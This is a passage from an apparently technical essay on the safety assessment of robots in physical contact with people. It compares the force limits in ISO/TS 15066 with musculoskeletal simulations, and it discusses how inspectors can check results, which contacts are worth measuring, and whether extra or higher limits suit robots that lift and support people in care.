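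The certificates would be harder to copy for humanoid robots, because car researchers had decades of cadaver tests in a few standard positions, whereas a humanoid can touch a person anywhere and in any posture. Cadaver tests also cannot check the simulated muscles, which are the main reason to choose a musculoskeletal model.

### Six contacts, and what each method can settle

| Contact | What the force limits settle | What a body model adds | Test still needed |
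|---|---|---|---|
| Arm or leg strikes someone | Whether force and pressure are acceptable for a working adult | Movement of the head and load on the joints, for different bodies and muscle tension | Force and pressure of the real robot, including its movements to regain balance |
| Hand or joint traps a finger or limb | Nearly everything | Load on a joint that the trap bends or twists | Force and pressure in every gap that can close |
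| Robot keeps pushing | Load on the skin and the tissue below it | Whether the person topples, and the load on joints they brace | Push against a force gauge, then gentle pushes on volunteers in a harness |
| Robot pulls, lifts or supports someone | Pressure of the grip | Torque and angle of each joint, strain in tendons, load on the back | Pulls on a mechanical shoulder, then gentle pulls on volunteers |
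| Robot falls on someone | That the contact fails | Which bones break, if it is a finite-element model | Falls onto a dummy, and tests of whatever keeps people out of the way |
| Robot's push makes someone fall | Nothing | How hard a push it takes, and how fast the head or hip lands | Volunteers in a harness for the recovery, a dummy for the landing |

The force limits provide most of what an assessment needs for trapped fingers and simple blows, which are probably the most common contacts in a factory. A body model adds most when a robot pulls, lifts or unbalances someone. Those contacts occur mainly in hospitals and homes, where the standard containing the limits does not formally apply.

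An elaborate simulation of a robot falling on someone is rarely worth the money. The contact exceeds the limits by so much that no plausible correction would make it acceptable, and the assessor would do better to spend the budget on preventing the fall or keeping people out of reach. The exception is a light robot for the home, where the assessor needs to know whether a child would survive the robot falling on them, and only a finite-element model of a child can address that.

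### A number that an inspector can check

A technician can run the robot into a measuring device at the workplace and read off a force, and an inspector can repeat the measurement the same afternoon. Both can explain the result to the person who will work beside the robot. This is a large advantage over body models, and would remain one even if the models were much better.

To check a musculoskeletal simulation, an inspector would need the model, the controller that drives its muscles, the robot's own software and someone who understands all of them. For pedestrian models, Euro NCAP requires the same software version and numerical precision in the certification runs and the final ones, and ideally the same number of processors. Reviewers receive the files for a full qualification in archives of 10 to 30 gigabytes. A European standard for simulated crashes into road barriers (CEN, 2020) shows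 that checking simulations is manageable. It includes a reporting template, validation rules and criteria for the qualifications of the people who run the simulations. But road barrier simulations are easier to check, because barriers have no active muscles and their makers simulate the same few crashes every time.

A body model is easiest to defend when its final result is something an inspector can measure. How far that is possible depends on what the assessor uses the model for.

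### Finding the contacts worth measuring

Measuring 1,000 combinations of robot movement, contact point and human posture would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, at the 50 minutes Kirschner and colleagues needed per measurement. With a musculoskeletal model, an assessor can simulate all 1,000 within a day or so, then measure only the ten with the worst predicted results, which takes a little over eight hours.

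In this use, the result depends on the measurement, so nobody has to trust the model, and the inspector can even ignore the simulation. A wrong prediction only wastes a test, much as in the rule on raised bonnets.

The risk is that the model ranks a harmful contact as harmless and nobody measures it. This is plausible, because the OpenSim model that failed on squatting also ranked the patients in the wrong order by knee load in walking. The assessor can reduce this risk by also measuring some contacts chosen at random. If none of 20 random contacts is worse than the worst of the chosen ten, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 14 per cent of all contacts are worse. This is a weak guarantee, but the 20 measurements take only 17 more hours, and a single contact worse than the chosen ten would show that the ranking cannot be trusted. With random measurements alone,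 the assessor would need about 300 results within a limit, which would take 250 hours, to show that fewer than 1 per cent of contacts exceed it.

The check works only if the instrument measures the quantity that the model ranked. An assessor can use a force gauge to confirm that a blow is hard, but needs the mechanical shoulder or the volunteers to confirm that a pull loads the shoulder more in one position than another. The saving is therefore smaller for the contacts where the model is most useful.

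### Extra limits on pushes and joint loads

A model can also supply limits that the table lacks. The balance calculation put the steady push that topples a frail person at about 28 newtons, so an assessor might limit a hospital robot to a steady push of 25 newtons at chest height, although the table permits 140. A woman who has lost a third of her strength can resist a wrist pull of about 55 newtons in the position in which shoulders tend to dislocate. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives a limit of about 28 newtons. Holding up a relaxed arm by the wrist takes roughly 15 newtons, so the robot could still wash or dress the arm. It could not pull a person out of a chair by the arms, but carers are taught not to do this either.

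Both limits are simple numbers that an inspector can check with a spring balance, because the modelling is finished before the robot arrives. Adding a limit also requires less evidence than granting a permission. The assessor has to find only one plausible injury that is missing from the table, and if the model overestimates the danger, the robot is gentler than necessary.

A stricter force limit is not always safer. If the robot reaches its limit while helping someone up and lets go, the person falls back and, after a drop of 20 centimetres, hits the seat at 2 metres per second. The assessor therefore has to specify what the robot does at the limit, such as holding still or lowering the person slowly, and test that response too.

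Different assessors would arrive at different limits because the calculated joint load depends heavily on the rule for dividing work between muscles. A company would be tempted to choose the rule that favors its robot. A limit that varies with the person's posture would be less restrictive than a fixed one, but the robot would have to sense posture reliably enough for a certified safety function. A fixed limit based on the worst posture is cruder but much easier to audit.

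Perhaps the model is therefore best used by the standards committee. The committee could run several models once, publish the assumptions and add rows for pulls and lasting pushes to the table. Assessors would then only have to measure. The rows would fit well in the successor to ISO/TS 15066, or in the clause on joint injuries in the draft for service robots, if ISO extended it beyond wearable robots.

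### Arguing for more force than the table allows

Robots that physically support people will need to press harder than the table permits. A humanoid that takes a third of a 75-kilogram person's weight on an arm behind their back presses with about 245 newtons, above the 210-newton limit for lasting contact on the lower back. Human carers press this hard every day without causing injury. The limit is meant for accidental contact at work, so it is a poor guide to help that someone has asked for. Because the table is only guidance, a maker may propose another value, and a body model looks like the obvious way to justify it.

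To justify a higher limit, the maker has to rule out every injury. A musculoskeletal model might show that 245 newtons is safe for the shoulder and spine, but not for the skin and ribs. Adding a finite-element model would cover those, but there is still no risk curve for torn tendons or dislocated joints. The company that wants the higher limit would usually also build and run the model, and an independent reviewer would have no certified models or agreed error limits to judge the result by.

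Crash research is also a misleading guide to acceptable risk. The chest injury curve gives a 0.4 per cent risk of serious injury for the strike that slightly exceeded the force limit. That would be excellent for a car crash, which most people experience rarely or never. But if a robot hit a co-worker this way once a week, the chance of at least one serious chest injury in 50 weeks would be about 18 per cent, assuming the curve holds at such low loads.

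When a higher limit may be justified, tests on volunteers can usually support it better than a simulation. In the tests by Behrens and colleagues, the pad of the forefinger tolerated more than its impact limit, so a committee could consider raising that limit without using a model. The breastbone and abdomen tolerated much less than their limits, which is evidence against raising those limits for accidental blows.

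That leaves wanted contact, such as lifting, where a body model could be useful for comparing the robot with a human carer. Researchers could measure the forces that trained carers exert on volunteers, run the same model with the carer's forces and with the robot's, and require the robot to load no joint more than the carer does. Some of the model's errors would cancel out because the body and posture are the same in both runs. Equal loads would not mean equal risk, however, unless the robot could notice when a patient stiffens or winces and ease off, as a carer does.
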